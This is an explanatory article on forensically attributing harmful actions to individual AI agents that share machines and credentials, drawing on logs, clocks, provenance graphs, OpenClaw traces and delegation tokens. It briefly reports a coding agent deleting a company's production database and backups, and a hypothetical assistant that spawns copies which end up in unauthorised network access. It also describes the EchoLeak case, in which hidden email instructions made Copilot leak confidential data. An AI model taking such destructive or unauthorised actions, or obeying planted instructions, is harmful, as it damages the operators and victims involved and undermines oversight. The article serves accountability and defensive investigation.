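# Attributing harmful actions to specific AI agents in a shared environment

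## What does it mean to say that a particular agent did something?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model, usually a large language model, to decide what to do next, and then acts through tools such as a database connection, a web browser or an email account. Companies increasingly run several agents in one environment, where they share machines, files and accounts and can affect each other's work. Some agents also start sub-agents to handle parts of a task. When these agents cause harm, such as by deleting records or breaking into a system, attribution means working out which agent did what, which of those actions caused the harm, and who should answer for it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five other national cyber agencies, lists attribution among the risks of the technology, saying that where several agents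 share a decision, it becomes "difficult to determine which component or design choice caused the error".

A model is a large file of numerical weights that a developer trains once and can then run any number of times. An agent, strictly, is one running instance of a model together with its instructions and tools, so ten copies started from the same settings are ten agents. A run is one agent's activity from start to finish, and a transcript records the run's inputs, the model's reasoning text, and the tool calls and their results. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys the agent, and the vendor is the company that hosts the model the agent calls. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes operator from vendor by what each controls and sees: the operator sets the agent's goals, prompts, tools and servers, while the vendor sees only the model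 calls that reach it and the account behind them. An operator that runs an open model on its own hardware has no outside vendor.

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) uses some of these words differently. It calls the configuration (the prompt, the persona and the permitted tools) an "agent" and the running copy a "workload".

An agent's model only produces text, and a surrounding program carries out the actions. The program sends the model the instructions, the conversation so far and any relevant files. The model returns text that may include a tool call, which gives the name of a tool and its arguments. The program executes the call, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, repeating this loop until the task ends. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) traces the loop on disk in OpenClaw, a popular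 open-source personal assistant. OpenClaw's transcripts record each tool call with its exact arguments and an identifier, which also appears in the result. "The agent deleted the file" therefore means that a tool call in that agent's run specified the deletion and a program carried it out, without implying anything about intention.

### One deleted table, six answers

Suppose an online shop uses three agents to keep its database tidy. Planner lists tables to remove, Checker looks at whether anything still uses them, and Cleaner issues the commands. All three log in through one service account (an account meant for software rather than a person). One night the table of customers disappears. The only relevant entry in the database log records that the account "db-maintenance" deleted the table at 02:14. Which of the three agents deleted it?

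| Level | Where an investigator looks | Answer | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential | Database log | The account "db-maintenance" | Planner, Checker, Cleaner, or anyone who had copied the password |
| Process | Records of the shop's servers | The program that held the database connection at 02:14 | Which agent the program was serving, if it serves several |
| Run | Transcripts | Cleaner's run that night, which contains the delete command | Why Cleaner issued the command |
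| Model | Configuration files, transcripts | The model behind Cleaner | Planner and Checker use the same model, and so do other companies' agents |
| Operator | Deployment and account records | The shop | Who at the shop set the permissions, and what they could have foreseen |
| Vendor | Logs of model calls | The company whose servers generated the command | Whether the vendor could have known what the command would do |

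All six answers are true at once, and people who argue about who did it are often using different rows. The credential row causes the most trouble in practice because it is the easiest to read, and here it names a group. Shared credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens used by more than one agent, are common. Otsuka and colleagues report that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared keys, and that only 21.9% treat an agent as an identity of its own. The Australian Signals Directorate advises developers to give every agent its own cryptographic identity. In the shop's case, the credential row would then identify a single agent, but the row for the run would not change, because a valid key proves only which agent connected, not what led it to act.

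Even when only one agent is involved, accounts of an action can attribute it at different levels. In April 2026, one command from a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental firms. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* quotes the founder, who names both the agent, Cursor, and the model it was running, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The article then turns to Railway, the cloud provider, whose system let the same command wipe the backups. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision". Railway fits none of the six rows well because it hosted the database and not the model, so a fuller table would need a row for whoever supplies the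 tools.

How far down the rows an investigator must go depends on the purpose. Assigning liability requires a chain of evidence from the harmful act to a person or company that can pay for the harm or change its conduct. Evaluation, which tests what AI systems can do and tend to do, requires identifying the exact run, with its model and instructions, because attributing a failure to the wrong agent leads developers to change something that was working.

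Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) name a similar pair of needs in *How to Count AIs*. "Thin" identity ties every act of an AI system to a human principal, the person or organisation it acts for. "Thick" identity distinguishes the AI agents themselves as units with stable and coherent goals. Their opening story shows why thick identity is hard to establish. The Claude app offers to speed up a user's slow home internet connection, and the user accepts. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, the copies bring in agents built on other companies' models, and three months later the FBI calls about unauthorised access to a defence contractor's network. Counting the AI actors by running instance gives eighteen Claudes plus the other agents, but counting them by shared goals might give far fewer.

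Defining an agent as a running instance settles that question by convention. This suits investigators because transcripts and processes belong to instances, whereas counting goals requires inferring them from behaviour. However, if seventeen copies were in effect pursuing one plan, naming the copy that sent the last command is accurate but not very informative.

### Three questions, three standards of proof

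"Which agent did it?" can also mean three different things at the same level. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for recording what groups of agents do so that outsiders can investigate later. It argues that current practice conflates the three meanings.

Reconstruction establishes what happened, in what order, and which agent performed each act. For the shop, a reconstruction might show that Planner put the customer table on its list at 01:50, Checker reported at 02:05 that nothing had read the table for ninety days, and Cleaner deleted it at 02:14. The evidence consists of logs and transcripts, which need to be complete and unaltered. Gruber and Hilgert similarly separate this stage from the rest, and describe its result as a factual record that does not yet explain why anything happened.

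Causal attribution establishes which of those acts brought the harm about. Cleaner's command was obviously one of them, but perhaps Checker's report was wrong and Cleaner would have stopped without it. No log entry can settle that, because the log doesn't record what would have happened if Checker had reported something else or stayed silent. The natural test is whether the table would have survived without Checker's report, but this test is hard to apply when several acts were each enough to cause the harm. Sardianos and colleagues want investigators to replay the recorded run many times with one act removed, and to report how often the harm still follows, with a margin of error.

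Accountability establishes which person or organisation must answer for the harm. It may be the shop, the engineer who gave Cleaner permission to delete live tables, or possibly a contractor who set the agents up. The evidence includes permissions, contracts and instructions, and *HANSARD* weighs who could have foreseen the harm and who could have intervened. Gruber and Hilgert sort individual acts into four categories: the user directly ordered the act, the agent derived it from an ambiguous order, the agent started it unprompted, or the records do not allow a decision. An order to "delete the customers table" and an order to "free up some space" can lead to the same command, but they make the person who gave the order accountable to very different degrees.

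The three answers may differ. Cleaner performed the deletion, Checker's mistaken report may have caused it, and the shop may be accountable to its customers whichever of the two was at fault.

Sardianos and colleagues tie each kind of claim to a minimum grade of evidence:

- E0 is a story that fits the available records. It may suggest hypotheses, and it does not count as evidence.
- E1 requires a sealed record from a recorder outside the agents' control, with proof that nobody changed entries or left any out. It supports a description of what the system recorded, which is to say a reconstruction.
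- E2 adds the replays, with their margin of error. From this grade upwards an investigator may claim that an act caused the harm.
- E3 adds corroboration from independent recorders in systems that different parties control. Only at this grade may a finding name a principal.

The authors expect E1 evidence to dominate in practice because it is easy to collect, and they worry that people will use it to accuse a named party. That worry seems right, because a tidy timeline is persuasive and readers can easily go from "Cleaner's run contains the command" to "the shop's contractor is to blame" without noticing the two missing steps.

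The scheme is nevertheless very strict. A deployment that did not set up sealed recording beforehand can never rise above E0, however careful the later investigation. OpenClaw keeps its transcripts as ordinary files in the user's home directory, so by this standard even a thorough examination of one machine would produce only hypotheses. Requiring E3 also makes more sense in some cases than others. A second independent recorder would add little in the case of the shop's deleted table, because the agents ran on the shop's servers under the shop's account and nobody doubts whose they were. It would matter much more if the command had come from an unknown outside agent. *HANSARD* is also only a design, with no working system yet, and its grades are engineering targets, while courts apply their own rules of evidence.

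### Why agents are harder to pin down than ordinary software

Investigators have asked the same three questions about ordinary programs for decades, and some of the difficulty is old. Web servers, for example, also run as many identical copies under one account. But it often matters little which copy of a conventional program handled a request, because any of them would have done the same thing with the same input. Copies of an agent may act differently even when the input is the same. Gruber and Hilgert fixed every condition they could control, gave OpenClaw the same request for a reminder more than once, and found that it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a notes file instead. One configuration may run as thousands of simultaneous instances, as Otsuka and colleagues point out, and any one of them may do something the others did not. An investigator who starts a fresh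 copy of Cleaner and sees it behave well has therefore learned little about the copy that ran at 02:14.

That copy may well be gone by then. Agents often exist only for the length of a task, and their traces can disappear soon after. OpenClaw deletes its runtime logs after 24 hours, and by default it clears entries from its register of sub-agents about an hour after creating them, sometimes sooner. The sub-agents' transcripts often survive on disk, so the loss is rarely total, but an investigator who arrives a week later has to know where to find them.

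Delegation makes the remaining records harder to read. When an OpenClaw agent starts a sub-agent, the parent's instruction appears in the sub-agent's transcript under the role "user", just as a human request would. Someone who reads only that file could blame a person for an instruction that another agent gave. The problem gets worse with longer chains of delegation. Arbel and colleagues cite one commercial model, Kimi K2.5, whose maker advertises swarms of up to 100 sub-agents, and Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that no production-ready standard could trace authority through several handovers to the human who first granted it. The US standards institute NIST has proposed a project that, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, would look at ways to trace an action to the non-human identity that performed it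 and then to the human authority that delegated the permission.

Older forensic tools do not address the influence of one agent on another. They follow links that the operating system records, such as one program writing a file and another opening it. If Checker influenced Cleaner, it did so with a sentence. The servers' records can show that a message arrived, but not that this sentence, among the thousands in front of the model, changed its decision. Sardianos and colleagues observe that, in principle, every word in an agent's context could have contributed to everything it did afterwards. Asking Cleaner for its reasons does not solve this problem, because a model's account of its own reasoning often leaves out what actually shaped the answer. *HANSARD* therefore treats such accounts as further material to explain and gives them no weight as testimony. Several vendors also pass on only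 a summary of the model's reasoning.

Finally, different parties hold different parts of the evidence. The victim sees what the agent did, such as the network traffic, the messages and the missing table. The operator holds the transcripts, the prompts and the server records. The vendor holds the model calls and knows which account made them, but it cannot see what they led to in the outside world. The shop is an easy case because the victim and operator are the same company. In the July 2026 intrusion into the AI platform Hugging Face, they were different organisations, and Chocron and colleagues note that attribution emerged only when the victim's investigation and a separate one at OpenAI connected. They think investigators can solve such cases one at a time, using platform records, financial trails and legal process. But they doubt that anyone can keep doing so at the rate at which agents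 will produce incidents, since each case needs its own negotiation between organisations over who will show what to whom.

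## How is the order of events rebuilt from logs?

Each party's records cover only its own machines, so investigators start with separate logs that may overlap, have inconsistent timestamps and omit events. Digital forensics, the practice of recovering evidence from computers, has a fairly settled method for combining them. Investigators preserve the records, collect copies from every machine, correct for clock errors, put the events in order, identify which events could have influenced others, and trace back from the harm. AI agents complicate the later steps more than the earlier ones.

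### Preserving and collecting the records

Investigators preserve the data first because examining a running system changes it. An investigator normally copies each disk in full, computes a hash of the copy (a short string that changes if anyone alters the data) and works on a duplicate. A written chain of custody records who held the copy, when, and what they did with it. If the hash still matches a year later, the data have not changed since collection, though they may already have been inaccurate then.

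Investigators can easily destroy evidence from agents by accident. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw deletes runtime logs older than 24 hours when it starts, so restarting it to see what it was doing may delete the relevant logs. Questioning the agent on the original machine is also unwise, since the conversation adds entries to its records and may lead it to rewrite its memory files. When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw still keeps the transcript, but renames it and removes it from an index.

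Investigators have to collect logs from every machine involved. For the online shop with three agents, that includes the vendor's log of model calls, which may not be kept for long. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, report that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policies. Under agreements with some approved customers, Anthropic and OpenAI normally store nothing. An investigator should therefore ask the vendor to keep its records before doing much else.

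### Correcting the clocks

Suppose the shop's agents run on two machines. Planner sends Cleaner a message telling it to delete an old table, and Cleaner does so. Cleaner's machine has an accurate clock and logs the deletion at 10:00:03. Planner's clock runs four seconds fast, so its machine logs the message at 10:00:05. An investigator who merges the two logs and sorts them by time will see the deletion two seconds before the message, as if Cleaner had acted on its own. Subtracting four seconds from Planner's entries puts the message first.

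| Event | Machine | Logged time | Corrected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner sends the order | Planner's | 10:00:05 | 10:00:01 |
| Cleaner receives the order | Cleaner's | 10:00:02 | 10:00:02 |
| Cleaner deletes the table | Cleaner's | 10:00:03 | 10:00:03 |
| Cleaner sends a reply | Cleaner's | 10:00:04 | 10:00:04 |
| Planner receives the reply | Planner's | 10:00:09 | 10:00:05 |

Errors of this size are quite possible. *Time*, a Princeton lecture on distributed systems by Lloyd and Freedman, puts the drift of a computer's quartz clock at about one second in 12 days, so an uncorrected clock could be four seconds off after seven weeks. Most machines correct their clocks over the network, but an investigator can't assume that a particular one did.

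Comparing the machine's clock with a reference clock when the logs are collected gives its error on that day, which may differ from its error on the morning of the deletion. The logged messages help estimate the earlier error. Cleaner's machine logged the order's arrival three seconds before Planner's machine logged sending it. Since a message can't arrive before it is sent, Planner's clock must have been at least three seconds ahead of Cleaner's. Cleaner's machine logged sending the reply at 10:00:04, and Planner's machine logged receiving it at 10:00:09, so the lead was at most five seconds. A lead of three to five seconds means the order was sent between 10:00:00 and 10:00:02, before the deletion.

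### Ordering events without clocks

The receipt of the message would have settled the order even if Planner's clock had been useless. The general rule comes from the computer scientist Leslie Lamport. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, defined a relation called "happened before", written a → b, by three conditions:

1. If a and b are events in the same process and a comes first, then a → b.
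2. If a is the sending of a message and b is the receipt of that message, then a → b.
3. If a → b and b → c, then a → c.

The second condition implies that sending the order happened before receiving it. The first implies that receiving it happened before the deletion, because both are events in Cleaner's process. The third then implies that sending the order happened before the deletion. This argument requires only the sequence of entries within each log and a way to match the sent message to the received one.

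Two events are concurrent, in Lamport's sense, if neither happened before the other, though a perfect clock might still show that one came earlier. Suppose Checker finishes a report at 10:00:02 but sends it to nobody until the afternoon. The report is concurrent with the deletion and can't have influenced it, even though it came a second earlier. Concurrency can therefore rule out an event as a cause, provided that the list of messages is complete. If Checker also left a note in a shared file, and nothing recorded Cleaner reading it, the two events would look concurrent even though one may have led to the other. If a → b, that establishes only that a could have affected b.

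Lamport also showed how to build this order into the records as a system runs. Each process keeps a counter and raises it between events. Every message carries the sender's count, and the receiver sets its own counter to a higher number. If Planner's counter is at 7 when it sends the instruction and Cleaner's is at 3, Cleaner's counter jumps to 8 on receipt, and the deletion gets 9. An event that happened before another always has the lower number. However, a lower number doesn't prove that one event happened before another, because concurrent events get numbers too.

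### From a timeline to a graph

A correct timeline still mixes the few events that matter with thousands that don't. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of evidence tracing in agents, argues that logs supply the chronology but analysing dependencies takes a graph. A provenance graph has a node for each process, file, message or agent, and an arrow wherever one could have influenced another. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web, published PROV-DM, a general vocabulary for such graphs, in 2013. A later extension, PROV-AGENT, adds prompts, responses, decisions and tool interactions. In their *HANSARD* design, Sardianos and colleagues also label each arrow with the kind of influence, such as "delegated", "wrote" or "read".

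Investigators then work backwards through the graph from the harm. Sardianos and colleagues trace this approach to BackTracker, a tool from 2003. BackTracker recorded events in which one object on a computer affected another, such as a program starting a second program or reading a file. After a break-in, an administrator gave it a sign of trouble as a starting point, and it read the log backwards. Whenever an event affected something already in the graph, BackTracker added the source of that event, and it skipped all other events.

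Applied to the night when the shop lost its customer table, the procedure starts from the missing table and might run like this:

- At 02:20, Checker reads a new price list. Checker isn't in the graph yet, so the investigator skips the event.
- At 02:14, Cleaner deletes the table. Cleaner goes into the graph.
- At 02:05, Checker sends Cleaner its report. Checker goes in.
- At 02:03, Checker reads the usage statistics. The statistics go in.
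- At 01:55, Planner writes a weekly summary that nobody opens. The investigator skips it.
- At 01:50, Planner sends its list of tables to the other two. Planner goes in.

The price list stays out although Checker read it, because it arrived too late to affect the report.

Tracing back from a suspicious change can greatly reduce how much of a log has to be read. On one decoy machine that intruders had broken into, a day's log held 155,344 objects and about 1.2 million events. Tracing back from an altered login program left 5,281 objects, still too many to read comfortably. Filters then hid files that programs had only read, a few files that nearly every session touches, and small helper programs, which left 24 objects and 28 events. Filters can hide a real link, so an administrator may need to run the trace several times with different filters. The chain also breaks when part of it happens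 outside the machine. If an intruder steals a password and logs in with it a week later, the trace goes back only to that login.

### Why context windows make tracing harder

Backward tracing works badly when one process has been running for a long time. A browser that has been open all day has read hundreds of pages, and as far as the operating system's log shows, any of them could have influenced a file it saved that evening. This problem is called dependency explosion.

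Lee, Zhang and Xu, in *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*, staged an attack that shows how hard it can be to trace a malicious program to its source. Over 29 minutes, a user kept a mail program and a browser open, visited 11 websites and received 14 emails. The user clicked a link in one of the emails, a phishing message, which led to the download of a hidden malicious program. Tracing back from that program led to the browser, and from there to 225 network connections, one of which was the source. The connection closest in time went to Google, so choosing it would have given the wrong answer.

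Their remedy relies on the loop in which long-running programs spend most of their time, handling one click or request after another. All 94 programs they examined had such a loop. Their tool treats each pass through the loop as a separate unit and records when work begun in one pass is finished in another. In the staged attack, this cut the graph from 354 links to 23, which led back to the phishing email.

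An agent also runs in a loop, but splitting its run into passes helps much less. A pass of a browser's loop usually handles one input, whereas each pass of an agent's loop sends the model its whole context window, which is all the text the model is given to produce its next output. Each pass therefore includes what earlier passes added. If an agent makes 100 tool calls and keeps every result in the context window, each result could influence every later call, which gives 99 + 98 + … + 1 = 4,950 possible links. Sardianos and colleagues consider this worse than the explosion in ordinary software.

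One proposal is to divide the agent's context by source. Each email, file or tool result becomes one unit, and a recorder outside the agent's control labels it on arrival. An investigator then looks for units whose wording or meaning overlaps with what the agent did next. An investigator with access to the model's internals can also measure how much weight the model gave each unit. Both methods only rank possible influences, so the investigator has to remove a unit and run the model again before claiming that it mattered.

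Ranking by overlap seems likely to work for only some kinds of influence. A web address copied from an email into a tool call is easy to match, but a "go ahead" message shares almost no words with the action that follows, even though it may have been the decisive influence.

### What OpenClaw leaves behind

In a forensic study of OpenClaw, Gruber and Hilgert catalogued the files that a real agent's actions affect. They installed one version of the assistant on a virtual machine running Debian Linux and read its source code to learn where it stores data. Then they performed one action at a time, such as sending a text or voice message, adding a calendar event, or having the assistant start a sub-agent. After each action, they saved an image of the disk and compared it with the previous one to list every file created, deleted, renamed or changed. They filtered out the operating system's own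 activity and checked the contents of the remaining files against the actions they had performed. Investigators in the field have no such list of known actions to check against, but they can use the catalogue to decide which files to examine.

The study sorts the traces into five kinds:

| Kind of trace | What OpenClaw keeps | Gap or difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | The model's reasoning text, next to its tool calls | Often only a summary from the vendor |
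| Identity and configuration | Model, permissions, persona files, backups of old settings | The full instructions sent to the model may not survive |
| Knowledge | Daily memory logs, long-term memory, a profile of the user | No record of the exact context at a given moment |
| Communication | Messages with times, uploaded files, and the sender's name and ID for Telegram | The transcript mixes what the user saw with what stayed internal |
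| Actions | Tool calls and results, schedules and their histories, a register of sub-agents | The register keeps its entries only briefly |

To find an action's origin, the investigator starts at the tool call in the transcript and reads backwards through the reasoning text to what preceded it. Gruber and Hilgert distinguish several possible origins.

The simplest cause of a call is a user's message that comes before it and that the reasoning text refers to. If the transcript belongs to a sub-agent, the parent agent may have written that message, so the investigator has to check the parent's transcript before blaming a person.

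An agent may also act on a memory entry, in which case its reasoning text cites a stored fact or preference that nobody mentioned in the conversation. The next step is to find out how the entry got there. Transcripts record when the agent reads or edits its memory files, along with the contents, so an investigator can often recover older versions. Transcripts don't show edits that a person made directly to the file.

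A scheduled job doesn't immediately follow a user request, but it has its own history file with times and outcomes. The job may run in the main session or a separate one, so its tool calls may be in a different transcript from the one where the investigator started.

The fourth possible origin of a step is the agent's own reasoning. Investigators infer this partly by elimination, when no message, memory or schedule explains the step and the reasoning text shows the model arriving at it. This is the weakest of the four findings, because the logs look the same whether another cause was absent or just wasn't recorded. Origins can also form a chain. A schedule may go back to a request that a user made months ago, and a memory entry may come from a web page that the agent once read.

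Nondeterminism also limits reconstruction, and the study identifies three sources of it. The model chooses its words partly at random. The program assembles a slightly different context each time as memory and workspace files change. Outside services give different answers at different times. Configuration files, stored credentials and folder layout were the same on every run, but the reasoning text, tool choices and memory entries that the agent wrote for itself varied. An investigator can therefore rely on the catalogue when searching another installation, but can't confirm a reconstruction by repeating the user's request and checking for the same traces. The absence of an expected file also doesn't show that the user never made the request. Gruber and Hilgert conclude that even a full set of inputs would not guarantee a single explanation of what the agent did.

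The study examined only disks, not working memory or network traffic, and its sub-agents all worked under one main agent. Its only evidence on several agents working together comes from Walker and colleagues' earlier study of AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building such groups. As Gruber and Hilgert summarise it, Walker and colleagues recovered the agents' definitions and instructions, but no reasoning text and no structured record of tool calls, and AutoGen kept no lasting log of messages between agents. Walker and colleagues weren't looking for reasoning text, so some may have been there. The lack of a message log is still a bad sign for shared environments, where messages between agents are the evidence investigators most need.

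### Which records should exist?

Ezell and colleagues approach the problem from the other end, by asking what developers and deployers should keep so that an investigator can explain an incident later. They want three groups of records:

- Activity logs contain the inputs and outputs of the model and of every other component of the agent, including the surrounding program, with times and identifiers.
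- System documentation covers the exact model and version, settings such as the random seed, and a log of changes. For severe incidents, investigators may also need access to the model itself.
- Tool information covers what each tool allowed the agent to do, how the agent gained access to it, any errors, and the state of the tool before, during and after use.

The last item deserves more attention when several agents share a tool, because one agent may change the tool's state between two calls by another. An incident report would contain only the less sensitive parts of this information, with personal details removed. Developers and deployers would keep the rest and give it to investigators on request.

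Ezell and colleagues use a flaw called EchoLeak to show what goes wrong without such records. In 2025, security researchers found that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. The public notices described what happened but did not include enough information to establish whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden text for a request from its user or had identified it as malicious and followed it anyway. These faults may need different fixes, and investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the reasoning text to tell them apart.

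Ordinary monitoring often leaves out the content of calls to AI models. Many companies record what their software does in formats published by OpenTelemetry, an open-source project. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation. For a call to a model, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* require the type of operation and the provider, and the name of the requested model where it is available. They recommend recording the number of tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write) and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. The messages, system instructions and tool definitions are "opt-in", so they are recorded only if someone turns them on. The conventions warn that messages are likely to contain personal data.

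OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* add fields for an agent's name and identifier, but require the identifier only "if applicable" and the conversation's identifier only "when available". For the shop, a minimal trace might show that an unnamed caller sent 18,000 tokens to a certain model at 02:13 and got 200 tokens back. If the three agents had no identifiers, the trace might not distinguish Cleaner from Checker, which is the same problem a shared credential creates.

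Such a trace is still useful because its spans can record which operation started which, and that gives part of the order without comparing clocks. A sudden jump in the number of tokens also shows roughly when something large entered the context, though not what it was. The formats are unfinished (their status is "Development"), and OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions* have since moved to their own repository, so the requirements may change. For now, an operator who wants the text as well as the token counts has to turn on text recording before anything goes wrong, and then look after a store of sensitive text that it may never need.

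## What do accounts and network traces identify?

A log entry usually identifies whoever acted by an internet address, an account name or a cryptographic key. Unlike a transcript, none of these belongs to a single agent. An address identifies a network connection, and anyone with an account's password can use the account. Before attributing an action to a particular run, an investigator has to work out how many agents could have left the same entry and which other record would tell them apart.

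### Addresses, ports and times

Police faced this problem with people long before it arose with agents. IPv4, the older and still common internet address system, allows only 4.3 billion addresses. As these ran out, internet providers began putting many customers behind one address, which is called carrier-grade address translation. The provider's equipment replaces each customer's private address with the shared one and assigns the connection a port, a number used to route replies to the right customer. At 02:14:07, one customer might be using port 40112 while a neighbour uses port 51877, and a few minutes later port 40112 may belong to someone else. To identify the customer, police need the address, the port and the exact time, and the provider must have kept a record of who had that port.

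Many websites log only the IP address and the time, not the port. In *Carrier Grade NAT (CGN) and Crime Attribution Online*, a 2017 presentation from the EU police agency Europol, Mounier cites research in which 95% of mobile operators and about half of fixed-line providers shared addresses. In a French case from 2016, investigators traced child abuse material on a cloud storage service to an address and a time, but had no port. The internet provider identified 50 people who had been using that address. Investigating all 50 delayed the case by several months and intruded on the privacy of 49 innocent people. In another case, police had to drop an inquiry into an advert for an assault rifle because the Swiss mobile operator could not identify the seller without a port.

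The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, had recommended in 2011 that servers log the port as well as the address. In 2012, Belgium's internet providers agreed to put at most 16 customers behind one address. By 2017, mobile addresses that reached the Belgian police had four users on average.

Elsewhere the groups can be far larger. *One IP address, many users*, Giotsas and Fayed's analysis of traffic at the internet company Cloudflare, says that one address may now represent hundreds or even thousands of users. Cloudflare's customers limit requests from shared addresses three times as often as requests from other addresses, although bots are no more common behind the shared ones. One person's misbehaviour probably leads to restrictions on others who share the address.

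For agents, the address can be even less informative. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) sent six browser-operating agents to decoy websites. Agents running on a user's computer arrived from the user's address, so the address alone could not distinguish the agent from the user. ChatGPT Agent, which runs in the cloud, always arrived from Cloudflare's network. The cloud versions of Browser Use and Skyvern each arrived from more than 30 networks, through services that relay traffic over home connections. Tracing one of those addresses would lead an investigator to a household unconnected to the agent.

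### Fingerprints of the software

When a program opens an encrypted connection, it first sends an unencrypted greeting that lists the encryption methods and options it supports. JA4 is a common way to condense this greeting into a short string. Programs built on the same networking code tend to send the same greeting, so a JA4 value identifies a kind of software.

The visits to the decoy websites, including visits by older bots and ordinary browsers for comparison, produced 21 JA4 values. OpenClaw and Claude's Chrome extension both operate the user's own browser, and they had the same values as people using Chrome. ChatGPT Agent produced a single value that no other tool had. Changing the underlying model made no significant difference.

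Even the best of these results identifies only a product. A website that recognises ChatGPT Agent still can't determine which user sent it. Two different fingerprints don't prove that there were two agents, because one program may send a different opening message when it resumes an earlier connection. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *Whose Agent Are You?* that the agents built on Gemini and Claude looked almost identical at the network level, so the researchers had to use mouse movements and key presses to tell them apart.

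### Tokens, accounts and keys

A service issues credentials to someone in particular, but they may not show who used them. After a login, for example, a service usually gives the user's program a session token, a string that accompanies every later request. Any person or program that has the string can normally use it. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *IDs for AI Systems* that such tokens usually identify a user or a device, and only within one service. If an agent uses its user's token, the log records the agent's actions as the user's.

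Otsuka and colleagues explain why this happens so often. OAuth, the usual standard for letting one program use another on a person's behalf, assumes that a human is there to consent and that authority passes only once, from the user to one program. Companies that apply it unchanged to agents either let the agents reuse the user's token or give them permanent keys with broad permissions. In both cases, no one can tell from the log who was accountable for what.

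A shared service account has the same effect as a shared internet address. In the online shop whose customer table disappeared, the database log lists "db-maintenance" for every command from Planner, Checker and Cleaner. If the log also contains the port, the shop's server records may show which process was using it, which identifies the agent if each one has its own process. But if all three send their commands through one tool server that keeps a single database connection open, the port leads only to that server. The investigator then has to compare the text and time of the command with the three agents' transcripts. If two transcripts contain the same command in the same second, the logs can't show which of those two agents was responsible. Sharing an account also makes it harder to respond, because changing the password stops all three agents.

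A signing key is stronger evidence than a password. The holder keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that the private key signed a message. The holder never has to send the private key, so intercepting a message does not reveal it. But a signature proves only that someone with access to the key signed. If three agents can read the same key file, any of them could have produced the signature. A signature also doesn't show why an agent made a request, since an agent that follows malicious instructions in an email signs just as validly as one that follows its operator. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) makes this point about tokens tied to a key, which make theft less useful but don't show that the model chose a tool for an authorised purpose.

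### A credential for each run

The obvious remedy is to stop sharing accounts. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes identities for users, for agents and for single tasks, and task identities expire soon after use. For the shop, an identity service could check which program is starting on which machine and issue a credential such as "cleaner/run-7731", valid for 15 minutes. Each use of the credential in the database log could then be matched to one transcript. If someone stole the credential and tried it at 03:00, it would fail because it would have expired.

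The identity service has to distinguish the agents, though. Cloud systems already issue credentials to running programs, and *Authorization Architectures* calls this valuable but notes that the credentials identify the runtime, not the user behind the request. If one program runs all three of the shop's agents, its credential would again cover all of them.

Many older databases accept only a name and a password. For these, an intermediary can hold the password, check each agent's permission and carry out the operation itself. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes one such system, MiniScope, in which the agent never sees a reusable credential and so can't leak it or pass it to another agent. However, the database then logs the intermediary's account for every command, so the shop can trace a command to an agent only if the intermediary's log and the database's log share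 a request number.

### Who acted for whom

A credential for each run identifies the agent but not the person it was working for. Token Exchange, an extension of OAuth, can record both. Suppose Dana, an engineer at the shop, asks Planner to tidy the database, and Planner starts Cleaner as a sub-agent to do the deleting. Planner exchanges Dana's token for one that names Dana as the user and Planner as the party acting. Cleaner then exchanges that token for another, whose core would look like this:

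```
{ "sub": "dana",
  "act": { "sub": "cleaner/run-7731",
           "act": { "sub": "planner/run-7702" } } }
```

The first line identifies the person whose authority the token carries. The outer "act" identifies the agent using the token now, and the inner one identifies the agent that handed over the task. Another field, "may_act", can limit who may act for whom.

Two papers disagree about whether these tokens preserve the chain of delegation. *Bounded Agents* (2026) accepts that the nested entries record the chain, but objects that nothing narrows the permissions at each step. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) says that the tokens name the original user but flatten the chain. Each may be right about some systems, because an issuer can leave the nested entries out. Both papers agree that the standard doesn't itself stop Cleaner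 from obtaining rights that Planner never had. The second therefore proposes requiring each agent's permissions to be a subset of its delegator's.

*AIP* (2026) proposes an identity protocol for agents that records the chain of handovers in the token. Each handover adds a block of 340 to 380 bytes. In a test with several agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the protocol accounted for 0.086% of the total delay. It rejected all 600 attacks that its designers tried.

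PROV-DM, the World Wide Web Consortium's vocabulary for provenance graphs, calls this relation "actedOnBehalfOf". It links a delegate to the party it acts for, optionally for one particular activity, and that party keeps some responsibility for the outcome. For the deletion, one arrow would run from Cleaner to Planner and another from Planner to Dana. Anyone who can write to the graph can add an arrow, so the arrows alone don't prove that the delegation happened. Delegation tokens can supply that evidence, because the issuer signs the token when delegating.

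The effect of each measure shows in the entry for the missing table:

| Arrangement | Actor in the log entry | Who could have used it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | db-maintenance | Planner, Checker, Cleaner, or anyone with the password |
| Dana's token, passed from agent to agent | dana | Dana, or any agent that received the token |
| Separate credential for each run | cleaner/run-7731 | That run, or a thief before the credential expired |
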